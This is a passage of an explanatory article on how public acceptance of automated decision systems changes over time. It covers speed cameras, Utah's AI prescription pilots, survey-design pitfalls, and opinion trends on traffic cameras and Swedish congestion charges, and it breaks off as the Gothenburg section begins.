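# How Public Acceptance of Automated Authority Changes Over Time

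## What automated authority is and how acceptance is measured

Automated authority is a machine's power to make, or directly trigger, decisions that bind people, such as fines, refusals or rulings. Speed cameras have been a modest example for decades. Road-charging systems bill drivers for entering a city, software scores benefit claims for fraud risk, and in October 2026 the US state of Utah began a trial in which an AI issues some medical prescriptions. Public support for such systems often changes after they are introduced. It has grown in some places, stayed level in others and fallen elsewhere. Researchers track these changes through surveys, referendums and experiments, and political philosophers ask how far, if at all, public support justifies this power.

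### One speeding ticket

When a driver passes a fixed camera in Kent, in south-east England, at 38 miles per hour where the limit is 30, the camera measures the speed and stores a digital record. Under the procedure that Kent Police last reviewed in July 2025, staff then download and view the record, check that a second method corroborates the speed, and judge whether the evidence is likely to lead to a successful outcome. If it is not, they cancel the case and note the reason. In one other automated step, a computer looks up the vehicle's registered keeper.

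At this point the police know which car was speeding but not who was driving. The law requires camera images to identify only the vehicle, according to Avon and Somerset Police. Within 14 days the keeper gets a notice of intended prosecution and a demand to name the driver, and has 28 days to reply, according to the British government's guidance page *Speeding penalties*. If the keeper names somebody else, the notice goes to that person, and the police repeat the step until someone admits to driving. At 38 in a 30 zone, the driver can then expect a retraining course or a fixed penalty. The minimum penalty is £100 and three points on the licence. From 51 miles per hour, the national guidelines call for a summons. If the case goes further, a police officer decides whether to prosecute, and a single magistrate may decide the case on paper without either side present. If the driver pleads not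 guilty, the case goes to trial.

In this example, machines do the measurement and the look-up. The measurement matters more, because without it nobody would have opened a case. But staff time limits how many measurements turn into tickets. For the cameras of National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, Kent commits to pursuing a minimum of about 250 to 300 offences per camera scheme each month. It pursues more only as capacity allows, starting with drivers who ignored a closed-lane signal and then choosing at random.

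The process still operates on a large scale. Bodyshop Magazine's *Speeding offences up nine per cent in a year* reports an official count of 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, and says that 51% of all driving offences ended in retraining and 37% in a fixed penalty. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026), the source of such figures for England and Wales, lists another 490,272 cancelled motoring cases separately.

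Human checking does not catch every fault. On some English roads with variable limits, a slight delay between signs and cameras caused the cameras to record drivers as speeding after the limit had changed. The government notice *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, published in December 2025, reports about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of more than six million activations on the affected roads. Police examine the evidence before they act, but some drivers still faced enforcement. The checks probably missed the error because a second reading of the kind Kent requires confirms the car's speed, and the error was in the speed limit.

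### Rules, predictions and judgements

A speed camera applies a fixed rule. Somebody set the limit beforehand, the driver could read it on a sign, and anyone who has the measurement can work out the result. The driver can then dispute only the facts: the speed, the sign, or who was driving.

A fraud score has no such rule to read. Suppose a benefits agency has records of past claims, some of them false. Software finds the features associated with false claims and uses them to score each new claim. The agency picks a cut-off, perhaps the top 2%, and withholds payment on claims above it until an investigator has reviewed them. A claimant above the cut-off may have done nothing wrong, since the score is an estimate based on other people's cases. Courts in the United States have used a comparable tool, COMPAS, which gives judges a risk assessment when they decide whether to detain someone before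 trial. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, observe that COMPAS gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that the state had previously held. Whoever chooses the data and features for such a tool influences the outcome, even when a judge signs the order.

An AI that decides an insurance claim or a request for treatment goes further, because it weighs the particulars of a case and makes the decision itself. In a current example, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on October 5, 2026 that the state had cleared an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physicians overseeing it in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process, drawing on the company's own post. An adult patient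 proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different review intervals (daily in the second stage, a weekly sample in the third), but in both accounts physician review decreases as the pilot progresses.

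To move from one stage to the next, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and must obtain the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce sets a higher threshold for Legion, another company whose AI handles prescription renewals, requiring more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. In an earlier renewal pilot run by the company Doctronic, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew during the first five months, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate, so some of the disagreement with the AI reflects doctors disagreeing with each other.

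Nolla's AI has little room for judgement. It covers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, can choose only among treatment pathways that people approved in advance. Its authority is also mild, because patients sign up for it and those it turns away can see a doctor. Still, patients cannot lawfully obtain a prescription drug without someone's approval, and here that approval increasingly comes from software. Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lasts twelve months, disclaims any state endorsement, and forbids Nolla to contract out of liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

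A machine's authority therefore comes in degrees. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss survey study, distinguishes four levels of human control: people decide alone, people decide with an AI's help, the AI decides and people can intervene, and the AI decides alone. Nolla's first stage is at the second level, and its last stage approaches the fourth. Someone who says they accept "AI prescriptions" might mean either stage.

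### Acceptance, trust, compliance and satisfaction

Acceptance here means a stated willingness to have a system in use. Trust is confidence that the system works well or that its operators mean well. Baumann and colleagues note that trust can help predict acceptance but is a distinct concept. A driver who has read about the faulty motorway signs may distrust cameras and still want one outside the local school. A claimant may believe that a fraud score is usually right but still think that only an official should be able to stop a payment.

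Compliance measures how people behave, which may not reflect what they think. Vehicle keepers name the driver because refusing is an offence, so their replies reveal little about their opinion of cameras. People can also favour a system and break the rule it enforces. British surveys have repeatedly found majorities in favour of speed cameras, while IAM RoadSmart, a road-safety organisation, calculates that police catch more than 6,800 people speeding every day, which it reads as "widespread disregard for limits". That number is also an imperfect measure of behaviour, because it rises when police install more cameras or hire more staff to process the records.

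Satisfaction is how users rate the service they received. Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions with AI tracks it along with safety and cost, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Satisfaction figures cover only people who chose to use the service, not everyone with a stake in it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Patients may be pleased with a renewal that takes minutes while the physicians who regulate the profession object to the arrangement. Speeding fines usually show the opposite pattern, since few people enjoy getting a ticket but many would still keep the cameras.

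A survey question can blur the differences between what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and what they do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review centred on North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that neither thoughts nor feelings translate directly into behaviour. They found use of AI rising steadily in countries where concern about it may outweigh optimism. They also warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Someone might answer "Do you support speed cameras?" differently from "Do you support more speed cameras on your way to work?", so a change of wording between two surveys can look like a change in opinion.

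### What each kind of survey can show

A single poll measures support on one date. It can also compare groups, such as people who live near a camera and people who don't, but it is usually a mistake to attribute a difference between them to living with cameras. Authorities put cameras where crashes happen, and residents of those places may have held different views before the cameras were installed.

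Researchers often measure change with a repeated cross-section, which puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. Baumann and colleagues did this in Switzerland, surveying 1,514 people in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 others in the summer of 2023, after it. This design can show that the national level has moved, but only if the change is larger than sampling error would explain. With two random samples of 1,500 and support near one half, sampling error alone will produce a gap of up to about 3.6 percentage points in 19 comparisons out of 20, so a two-point rise is weak evidence of change. Because the respondents differ each time, the design also cannot show which individuals changed their minds, or whether any did.

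Suppose that 40% of daily drivers support cameras, as do 70% of people who rarely drive. Total support is the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's share of the population. If daily drivers shrink from 90% of the population to 60%, total support rises by nine points even though nobody has changed their mind. In the last row of the table, support also drops by five points within each group.

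| | Share of population (first / second group) | Support within each group | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% / 10% | 40% / 70% | 43% |
| Only the shares change | 60% / 40% | 40% / 70% | 52% |
| Shares change, and both groups cool | 60% / 40% | 35% / 65% | 47% |

In that last case, total support rises four points even though support for cameras has fallen in every group. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the trend within each group or by recalculating the later survey with the earlier group shares. Either method works only if the survey recorded the relevant characteristic. Over a decade or more, a good part of a trend can come from older people dying and younger ones coming of age.

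A panel survey questions the same people more than once and so avoids the problem. It also shows changes of opinion that cancel out in the totals. If support is 50% in both years, a panel can distinguish a public in which nobody moved from one in which a fifth of people switched to support and another fifth switched away. However, dropout can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 people start, half of them in favour, and 100 opponents drop out before the second round. Support among those who remain is 56%, although nobody changed their mind. Analysts can remove this false rise by comparing only the people who answered twice, but the result then describes only the kind of people who keep answering surveys.

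None of these designs isolates the effect of the system, because other events can also change opinion. A fatal crash or a change of government can shift opinion in places with and without cameras. A before-and-after study with a comparison area accounts for this by measuring opinion in both. Suppose support rises from 45% to 57% in a town that installs cameras, and from 44% to 50% in a similar town that does not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, (57 − 45) − (50 − 44), or six points. This assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the cameras. The estimate fails if residents of the second town drive through the first every day, or if the "before" survey took place after an angry public debate had already lowered support. Even a sound estimate does not explain why the cameras changed opinion. Residents may have learned that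 the cameras cut crashes, grown used to them, or stopped resisting what they could not prevent.

Researchers have had few high-quality tracking studies on AI. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and still listed the lack of such studies among the field's main gaps.

### Two senses of legitimacy

When a well-made study finds that acceptance of a system has risen, the system has gained sociological legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority is entitled to rule. Social scientists take this sense of legitimacy from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom authority rests on people's belief in it. Normative legitimacy is the entitlement itself, whatever people believe. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate, an example from Stone and Mittelstadt, is making a normative claim,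 which a poll with 80% in favour would not refute. The two kinds of legitimacy often coincide, since people can have good reasons for what they accept. But Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that people become less willing to re-examine an institution the more deeply it settles into daily life, so the exposure that raises acceptance may also make acceptance a poorer guide to entitlement. Evidence can therefore show what changes acceptance once a system is in place, but deciding what that acceptance justifies also takes moral argument.

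## What repeated surveys show about traffic cameras

Several governments have ten or twenty years of opinion surveys on speed cameras, and the trends differ. Britons became more favourable to cameras between the mid-2000s and 2017. New Zealanders' views on whether cameras are run fairly were much the same in 2022 as in 2002. In Northern Ireland, support has stayed above 80% since 2007, but belief that cameras prevent collisions seems to have fallen recently. The surveys in all three places questioned a new sample each time and later changed how they reached people, which matters a good deal when comparing results over time.

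### Britain

The British figures come from British Social Attitudes, an annual survey of adults in England, Scotland and Wales. The Department for Transport paid for questions on it from 2002 to 2018. *British Social Attitudes Survey 2017* (Cummings, 2018) reports responses to three statements about speed cameras. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting those who agreed or disagreed.

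| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neither, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed cameras save lives" (2005 to 2017) | 42% to 60% | 31% to 17% | 27% to 23% |
| "Speed cameras are mostly there to make money" (2004 to 2017) | 58% to 42% | 22% to 27% | 20% to 31% |
| "There are too many speed cameras" (2008 to 2017) | 47% to 29% | 23% to 30% | 30% to 41% |

Opinion on whether cameras save lives shifted from disagreement towards agreement, with agreement rising by 18 points and disagreement falling by 14. Agreement that cameras are used to raise money fell by 16 points, but disagreement rose by only five, and the rest of the change went to neutral answers. Views on whether there are too many cameras changed in the same way. By 2017 most Britons believed that cameras save lives, and fewer were annoyed by them, but those who agreed that cameras are used to raise money still outnumbered those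 who disagreed by 42% to 27%.

Changes as large as the 16-point fall are too big to be explained by chance. In 2017 interviewers reached 2,963 people, a response rate of 46%, and roughly 1,000 people completed each of the three versions of the questionnaire that included transport questions. With two samples of 1,000, and with the allowance Cummings makes for the survey's complex sampling, chance can produce a gap of about five points between one year and another. Changes over a single year are often within that range. The Department for Transport's *British social attitudes survey 2016* reports that 56% agreed that cameras save lives, and the rise to 60% a year later could be noise.

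The choice of starting year makes the improvement in opinion look somewhat larger. Highways Magazine's *Public increasingly supporting speed cameras* calls the 2005 figure of 42% a low, and the official release measures the fall in "too many cameras" from 2008, even though its chart begins in 2005. Some of the British rise may be recovery from a period when cameras were unusually unpopular.

In the same survey, 91% agreed in 2017 that people should drive within the speed limit. That share had been stable since 2005, so greater respect for limits cannot explain the more favourable view of cameras. But opposition to speed bumps in residential streets, which involve no identification or fines, also fell, from 41% in 2009 to 30% in 2017. Opposition to higher car taxes for the sake of the environment dropped too, to a low of 45%. Part of the change in opinion on cameras therefore probably came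 from greater acceptance of restrictions on driving in general.

The rules also changed. Until 2007, local partnerships of police and councils could recover the cost of their cameras from the fines, which gave people some reason to suspect that the cameras were about money. After that, the government kept the fines and paid councils a road-safety grant. In 2010 a new government cut that grant, and some areas turned their cameras off. Oxfordshire's fixed cameras were off from August 2010 until the following April. Meanwhile, many drivers were taking retraining courses instead of penalty points, and 1.2 million people attended one in 2017, according to the RAC Foundation's *Four in five people doubt speed camera effectiveness* (2018).

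Drivers who learned that councils no longer relied on income from fines had a new reason to stop calling cameras a money-making device. The survey cannot distinguish them from drivers who stopped objecting only because they had passed the same camera for ten years, an effect called habituation. But exposure did not grow steadily in these years, since cameras were temporarily out of use in some areas while approval was rising nationally.

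### When the method changes

In 2019, the Department for Transport moved its questions to a new survey. The *National Travel Attitudes Study* (2019) found that 59% of respondents agreed that cameras save lives, 20% disagreed, and 41% said the cameras are mostly there to make money. These figures are similar to the British series' 2017 results, but they come from 1,384 people aged 16 and over, in England only, who had already completed a travel survey and agreed to further contact. These respondents filled in an online form, whereas interviewers had visited the earlier ones.

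Comparing only English adults shows how much the change of method mattered. Between 2017 and 2019, agreement that cameras are mostly for money barely moved, from 42% to 41%, but disagreement rose from 27% to 37%, after rising only eight points in the previous twelve years. The department suggests that a drop in "neither" and "don't know" answers may have inflated the increase. Support for speed bumps among English adults also jumped, from 46% in 2017 to 59% in 2019, having been 44% in 2006. People who volunteer for more surveys, and who answer on a screen, seem readier to take a side. If the new method also raised agreement that cameras save lives, the 59% who agreed with that in 2019 could conceal a small fall since 2017. Researchers can use the new sample as a panel, an advantage Cummings pointed out when the department was planning it.

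The wording of a question can affect results as much as the survey method. In March 2018, about five months after the official survey's 2017 interviews ended, the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 2,203 members of its online panel for the RAC Foundation, a transport research organisation. In that poll, 57% saw cameras as revenue generators, while 42% in the official survey thought they were mostly there to make money. The gap is almost as large as the decline in the official series since 2004. The word "mostly" and the different kind of sample are more plausible explanations than such a large change in opinion over one winter. Someone who suspects that cameras are there for both safety and money can reject the claim that they are mostly there to make money.

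The same poll found both acceptance and scepticism. Eighty-three per cent thought that drivers slow down only as they pass a camera, and half thought cameras did not effectively discourage offending. Yet 70% backed automated enforcement if it led to fewer deaths and injuries. That condition makes it easy to say yes, because anyone who says no appears to put the cameras' faults above people's lives. The result also doesn't show whether respondents believe that cameras reduce deaths and injuries. Fifty-six per cent thought that published data, which the RAC Foundation was arguing for, would raise confidence in the cameras.

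IAM RoadSmart's *Speed cameras* (2016) likewise reported that support remained widespread, and it argued that cameras often reduce casualties significantly. The two organisations have different emphases, but each chose questions relevant to its own case. That does not make either result wrong, but a reader should check which statement people were responding to before comparing one sponsor's percentage with another's.

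### Northern Ireland

The Northern Ireland Road Safety Partnership, which is responsible for the cameras there, also sponsors the survey questions about them. It began work in July 2003, placing speed enforcement at sites with a history of collisions, and it has to monitor what the public thinks of it. Its questions first appeared in a survey in 2007, so there is no measurement of opinion from before the cameras or from their first years, when opinion might have changed most.

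The figures up to 2016 come from the NI Road Safety Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2016 Results Report* (2017). The two later surveys in the table come from the Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2019/20 Report* (2020) and *Public Attitude Survey 2023/24 Report* (2024), both of which leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Share agreeing | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019/20 | 2023/24 |
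|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer collisions are likely where there are cameras | 70% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| The primary aim is to save lives | 80% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 69% |
| Cameras are an easy way of making money | 49% | 52% | 50% | 47% | 47% | 63% | 56% |
| Cameras should be supported as a way of reducing casualties | 86% | 85% | 86% | 87% | 88% | 83% | 81% |
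| There are too many in our local area | 5% | 7% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Support stayed between 85% and 88% over the first nine years, even though enforcement became tougher. The partnership notes that the speed at which enforcement starts came down in that time and that detections rose markedly. The added exposure to enforcement didn't win many people over, though at 86% there was little room for support to rise.

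That high figure partly reflects the wording of the statement, which describes cameras as "a method of reducing casualties" and so gives people a reason to agree. Many people who supported cameras also doubted the motives behind them. In 2016, 88% supported cameras when asked this way, and 47% called them an easy way of making money out of motorists. The two shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the sample must have agreed with both.

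The later columns are harder to interpret because the survey changed. The government's statistics agency discontinued the original survey in 2018, and the partnership moved its questions to the Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey, which two universities run. In the first survey after the move, the share of respondents calling cameras easy money rose from 47% to 63%. Excluding "don't knows" explains only about four of those 16 points. Some of the rest may be a real increase in suspicion, but the partnership treats 2019/20 as a new baseline, with no comparable earlier data.

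The survey then moved to the web because of the pandemic. For 2023/24 the researchers wrote to 8,000 addresses and got 1,200 complete responses, 97% of them online. The response rate was 15%, compared with 43% in 2016. Excluding "don't knows", the share expecting fewer collisions at camera sites fell from 76% to 62%. Including them, the fall was similar, from 70% to 58%. The 58% figure comes from ARK, the research hub behind the survey. The partnership warns that the two surveys are not directly comparable.

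People are more likely to agree with a statement when an interviewer reads it to them than when they are alone with a screen. If this explained the whole change, agreement should have fallen for statements both friendly and hostile to cameras, and it largely did. Agreement fell for six of the survey's seven statements, including the hostile one about easy money, which went from 63% to 56%.

Two answers do not fit this explanation. The share of people who agreed that there are too many cameras locally rose from 9% to 14%. When people were asked which kind of camera is best at saving lives, the share who said none is effective rose from 5% to 17%; it had been 3% in 2016. Even this rise is not conclusive, because people may find it easier to pick "none" on a screen than to volunteer it to an interviewer. But some of the loss of belief is probably genuine, though how much is unknown.

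Support meanwhile fell only from 83% to 81%. In 2023/24, close to a fifth of those with an opinion supported cameras as a way of reducing casualties without agreeing that they make collisions less likely. The gap was just as wide in 2009, when 85% supported them and 65% expected fewer collisions. Some of these supporters may think cameras make crashes less severe, or may like to see dangerous drivers caught. Others may have said they support cameras because they favour road safety in general.

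The age pattern does not fit well with the idea that exposure alone increases acceptance. People aged 18 to 24 in 2023 had grown up with the partnership's cameras on Northern Ireland's roads, yet they were the least convinced by them. Half expected fewer collisions at camera sites, compared with 71% of people aged 65 and over, and a quarter thought there were too many cameras nearby, compared with 9%. Young people were also the least convinced in 2019/20. Still, 83% of them supported the cameras in the latest survey, slightly more than the average. The age groups are small, and young people differ from pensioners in many other ways, including how they drive.

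### New Zealand

New Zealand has the longest of the three records. Its road-safety survey began in the mid-1990s, soon after the police introduced speed cameras, and has run annually since, though *Public Attitudes to Road Safety 2020* (Graham, 2021) mentions a gap between 2016 and 2020. Unlike the British survey, it includes a question about fairness: whether people agree that "the way speed cameras are being operated is fair".

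The share of New Zealanders who think traffic cameras are operated fairly hardly changed between 2002 and 2022. In 2002, 61% agreed that cameras help to reduce road trauma and a similar number thought they were operated fairly, according to Scoop's *Survey shows road safety messages getting through*. The Land Transport Safety Authority's *LTSA survey public attitudes road safety 2004 summary results* put the fairness figure at 59%. In 2007 it was again close to 61%, according to Scoop's *New Zealanders support road safety messages* (2007). NZTA, the transport agency that took over the survey in 2020, found 64% that year and 63% in 2022, according to its *Public Attitudes to Road Safety 2022 Report* (2022). The survey moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews during this period, which might hide some change, but the results don't suggest that acceptance grew steadily.

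New Zealanders in 2002 already believed that cameras improved safety about as widely as Britons did in 2017. The survey wording differs, so the levels are only roughly comparable. Still, the British rise may owe more to how low opinion had sunk by 2005 than to any general effect of living with cameras.

Belief that New Zealand's traffic cameras save lives could also fall quickly. In 2020, 65% agreed that the cameras help to lower the road toll. In 2021, 60% agreed that they help to reduce road deaths, and in 2022, 51% did. The change in wording makes the first drop harder to interpret. The second drop, between two telephone samples of about 1,670 people each, is much larger than chance would explain. The share who disagreed rose from 22% to 32% over the two years.

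New Zealanders' support for enforcement in general held steady. In 2020, 74% believed that enforcing the speed limit helps to reduce deaths, and in 2022, 73% did, although that statement's wording also changed slightly. The perceived fairness of cameras was equally stable, even as people came to doubt what cameras achieve. NZTA describes mobile camera hours as steady, so a surge of new cameras did not provoke this doubt. The share of people who thought the risk of being caught speeding was small rose from 40% to 48% in a year, and NZTA remarks that cameras people rarely see will deter less. That may be related to the lost confidence, but the survey did not test this.

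Some of the strongest doubt came from people who use the roads most. In 2022, 51% of people with a heavy-vehicle licence disagreed that cameras reduce deaths, up from 38% two years earlier. Among the public, the 2022 figure was 32%. Professional truck drivers pass many cameras and have more to lose from a suspended licence. Frequent contact with a system can give people grounds for complaint as well as time to get used to it.

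NZTA was planning to move the survey online, so in the third quarter of 2022 it ran an online version alongside the telephone survey. NZTA's *Public attitudes to road safety* explains that the aim was to learn how the switch would affect the answers. Britain and Northern Ireland had not run both versions side by side for their surveys.

| Statement, July to September 2022 | By telephone: agree / disagree | Online: agree / disagree |
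|---|---|---|
| The way speed cameras are being operated is fair | 63% / 18% | 49% / 17% |
| Using speed cameras helps to reduce road deaths | 51% / 32% | 53% / 23% |

People surveyed by telephone were 14 points more likely than those surveyed online to call the cameras fair, but no less likely to call them unfair. About a third of the online sample was neutral or had no opinion, roughly twice the share on the telephone. Presumably many people with no real view say "fair" when an interviewer is waiting for an answer. On the question about road deaths, agreement was about the same with both methods, but disagreement was lower online. No single correction would therefore convert a telephone series into an online one. In Northern Ireland, belief that cameras reduce collisions fell by 14 points and support for cameras fell by two when the survey moved online. The new method may likewise have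 affected those two questions to different degrees.

NZTA's *Road User Safety Monitor* (2025) gives an online figure of 47% for perceived fairness in the year to June 2025, almost unchanged from the online figure for 2022. It is 16 points below the 2022 telephone figure, but comparing results from the two survey methods would misleadingly suggest a collapse. Quarterly results since the start of 2024 have stayed between 45% and 50%, with disagreement between 16% and 19%. Belief that cameras reduce deaths has ranged from 47% to 54%.

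The latest survey also measured views on effectiveness, fairness and support for more cameras separately. Seventy-one per cent of New Zealanders say that cameras are effective in cutting the number of people who speed, and 52% say that they reduce deaths. Fifty-seven per cent would support more cameras, while 47% say that the present ones are fairly run. Another 27% are neutral on fairness and 8% do not know, so most of those who do not call the cameras fair do not call them unfair either. Quite a few people appear willing to accept more of an automated system without having formed a view on whether its operation is fair.

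NZTA's *Annual report 2025* (2025) says that the agency took sole responsibility for all safety cameras on July 1, 2025, after a transfer from the police. The interviews for the 2025 survey ended the day before. Later surveys will therefore measure opinion of cameras that their own sponsor operates, as Northern Ireland's surveys always have. The agency now calls them "safety cameras", a name that had replaced "speed cameras" in the questionnaire by 2024. Results under the new name have been close to the online results from 2022, so the change does not seem to have increased support much.

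### American places that kept their cameras

Much of the US evidence on public opinion is local, and a good part of it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. Insurers gain from fewer crashes, and the institute has long argued for cameras.

One of its studies followed Montgomery County, Maryland, a suburban area outside Washington that introduced speed cameras on residential streets and near schools in 2007. About six in ten drivers there supported the cameras some months after the launch, and about the same proportion did in the autumn of 2014. By then nearly all drivers knew of the programme, and most had received a camera ticket or knew someone who had. As in Northern Ireland, a majority already supported the cameras when the surveys began.

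The institute's best-known survey covers red-light cameras, which photograph vehicles that enter a junction after the signal has changed. In 2011 the institute telephoned about 3,000 drivers in 14 large cities where such cameras had been running for years. About two-thirds were in favour. The main objections were that cameras make mistakes and that cities install them for revenue. Because this was a single poll, it doesn't show whether support had grown.

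The study's sample also included only cities whose cameras were still running, which excluded cities where opposition had been strong enough to remove them. Suppose that 20 cities install cameras. In 14 of them support is 66%, and in the other six it is 40% and the cameras are removed. A survey of the remaining 14 would find 66% support, while the average across all 20 is about 58%. The higher figure could be mistaken for growing acceptance even if nobody in any of the 20 cities had changed their mind.

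The researchers partly addressed this by adding a separate sample of 300 drivers in Houston, where voters had rejected the cameras in 2010. Strong supporters were about as common there as in the 14 cities. Strong opponents were clearly more common, making up more than a quarter of drivers in Houston and fewer than a fifth in the 14 cities. One city cannot represent every place that gave up its cameras, and the campaign before the vote may have hardened opinion in Houston. But the comparison suggests that voters can reject cameras even where many people strongly support them, if enough others strongly oppose them. An average level of support, which most of these surveys report, would not show this.

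## Why opinion on Swedish road charges changed after they began

Northern Ireland's surveys began about four years after its cameras were introduced, too late to record how opinion changed at the start. In Sweden, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave its centre in 2006, and Gothenburg followed in 2013. Researchers surveyed residents before and after the launch in both cities. Support rose each time, and the researchers tested several explanations.

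With Swedish road charges, as with a speed camera, a machine's reading triggers a demand for payment. At each crossing point in Gothenburg, a camera photographs the car's number plate from ahead and behind, and software inside the camera reads the registration. The owner then gets a monthly invoice or pays automatically by direct debit. The cameras identified 80% of passages correctly in the first month and 94% by the autumn, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2015), in *The Gothenburg congestion charge. Effects, design and politics*.

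Swedish law treats the road charges as taxes. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) analysed registry data on all Swedish citizens and their cars and found that the charges are weakly regressive in both cities, weighing slightly more on people with low incomes. People may oppose the charges because they dislike the price, the limits on driving or the way politicians spend the money, so those who come to accept them have not necessarily changed their minds about automated authority. The system also applies a fixed public rule, as a speed camera does, so growing acceptance of it may not carry over to an AI that judges individual cases.

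### Stockholm from promise to routine

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that the city would have no road tolls in the coming term. The party won, but it needed the Greens to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) uses six surveys to trace what followed. Opponents attacked both the charge and the broken promise. Of the newspaper articles on the subject, 39% were negative and 3% positive. Support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the launch.

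The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. By April, 53% of people with an opinion said they would vote for the charges. The authorities switched the system off before the referendum that September, in which 53% of valid votes were in favour. The centre-right parties that won power on the same day had promised to respect the result, and they brought the charges back in 2007. By 2011, 68% supported the charges, whereas two-thirds had opposed them about six years earlier.

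| "How would you vote in a referendum about the charges?" | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 30% | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| No | 50% | 59% | 43% | 28% | 27% |
| Don't know | 11% | 10% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Yes, among those with an opinion | 43% | 34% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

Eliasson uses the last row as his measure of support, but it doesn't show that the two big jumps came about differently. In 2006, people moved from "no" to "yes". In 2007, the share saying "yes" rose by only three points, while "no" fell by 15 and "don't know" rose by 11. Strong feelings had faded on both sides, with "certainly no" falling from 35% to 16% and "certainly yes" from 32% to 26%. Much of the second jump therefore looks like opponents losing interest. The 2007 survey also covered only the city, where support was usually three points higher than in the county as a whole.

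Commentators mostly explained the change by saying that drivers had seen the charges work. Eliasson's surveys provide little evidence for this. The share of people who thought the charges reduced congestion rose somewhat at the launch, stayed level in 2007 and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, although the measured fall in traffic had lasted. Support rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77% among people who saw "some benefits", and more than tripled even among those who saw no effect. However, these groups contained different people each year. A supporter who forgot how bad the traffic used to be would move into the "no effect" group and raise its level of support, so the lack of lasting change in overall belief is better evidence against the commentators' explanation.

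Personal gain does not explain the change either. Support among drivers who often paid the charge rose from 15% to 53%. Support also rose among people without a car, and before the launch it had fallen most among people who did not expect to pay.

Eliasson favours the explanation, which he admits is partly speculative, that people came to see the charge differently. Before the launch, both sides made moral arguments, with supporters appealing to the environment and opponents to personal freedom and a broken promise. Then the referendum gave the charge a mandate, the parties that had opposed it adopted it, and politicians earmarked the revenue for a new motorway bypass, which signalled that driving was still respectable. After that, people could judge the charge as a technical measure. If he is right, Stockholm's residents accepted the charge because they had new reasons to, rather than because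 they got used to it.

Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009), in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, also doubt that better knowledge of the traffic effects drove the change. They suggest that people learned from experience how the charges affected their own well-being. A driver who had dreaded the charge, for example, might find that it barely changed their week. Asking people about congestion would not reveal this kind of learning.

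### Changes that people did not notice

Eliasson estimates that people did not notice more than half of the change in their own attitudes. In the spring of 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charges that year. In December 2007, when researchers asked about the same period, only 13% said so. Yet the share of people intending to vote "yes" had risen by 19 points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, so at least 19% of people must have switched to "yes". By late 2007, some of them no longer reported any change.

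"Forgotten" is more exact than "unnoticed", because in 2006 many people did say that their opinion had changed. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys questioned different people and the later one left out the suburbs. But Eliasson points out that voters in general tend to forget that they ever held a different opinion. Someone who no longer remembers opposing the charge cannot say why they stopped, so interviews conducted years later will not reveal the cause.

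Drivers were no better at describing their own travel. In 2006, with the charges in place, 24% of car owners said they drove into or out of the centre less often because of them. Car owners' combined answers implied that trips had dropped by 5% to 10%, but private car trips had actually fallen by about 30%. Drivers had therefore given up roughly three-quarters of the lost trips without noticing, and too little time had passed for forgetting to explain this. Many residents had worried before the launch about having to rearrange their lives, but much of the rearranging seems to have been too slight for them to notice.

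### The Gothenburg survey

Gothenburg is smaller than Stockholm, less congested and more dependent on cars. Its politicians introduced the charge mainly to fund a package of transport projects, the largest of which was a rail tunnel under the city centre. All the parties on the city council backed the plan before the launch, although most residents did not.

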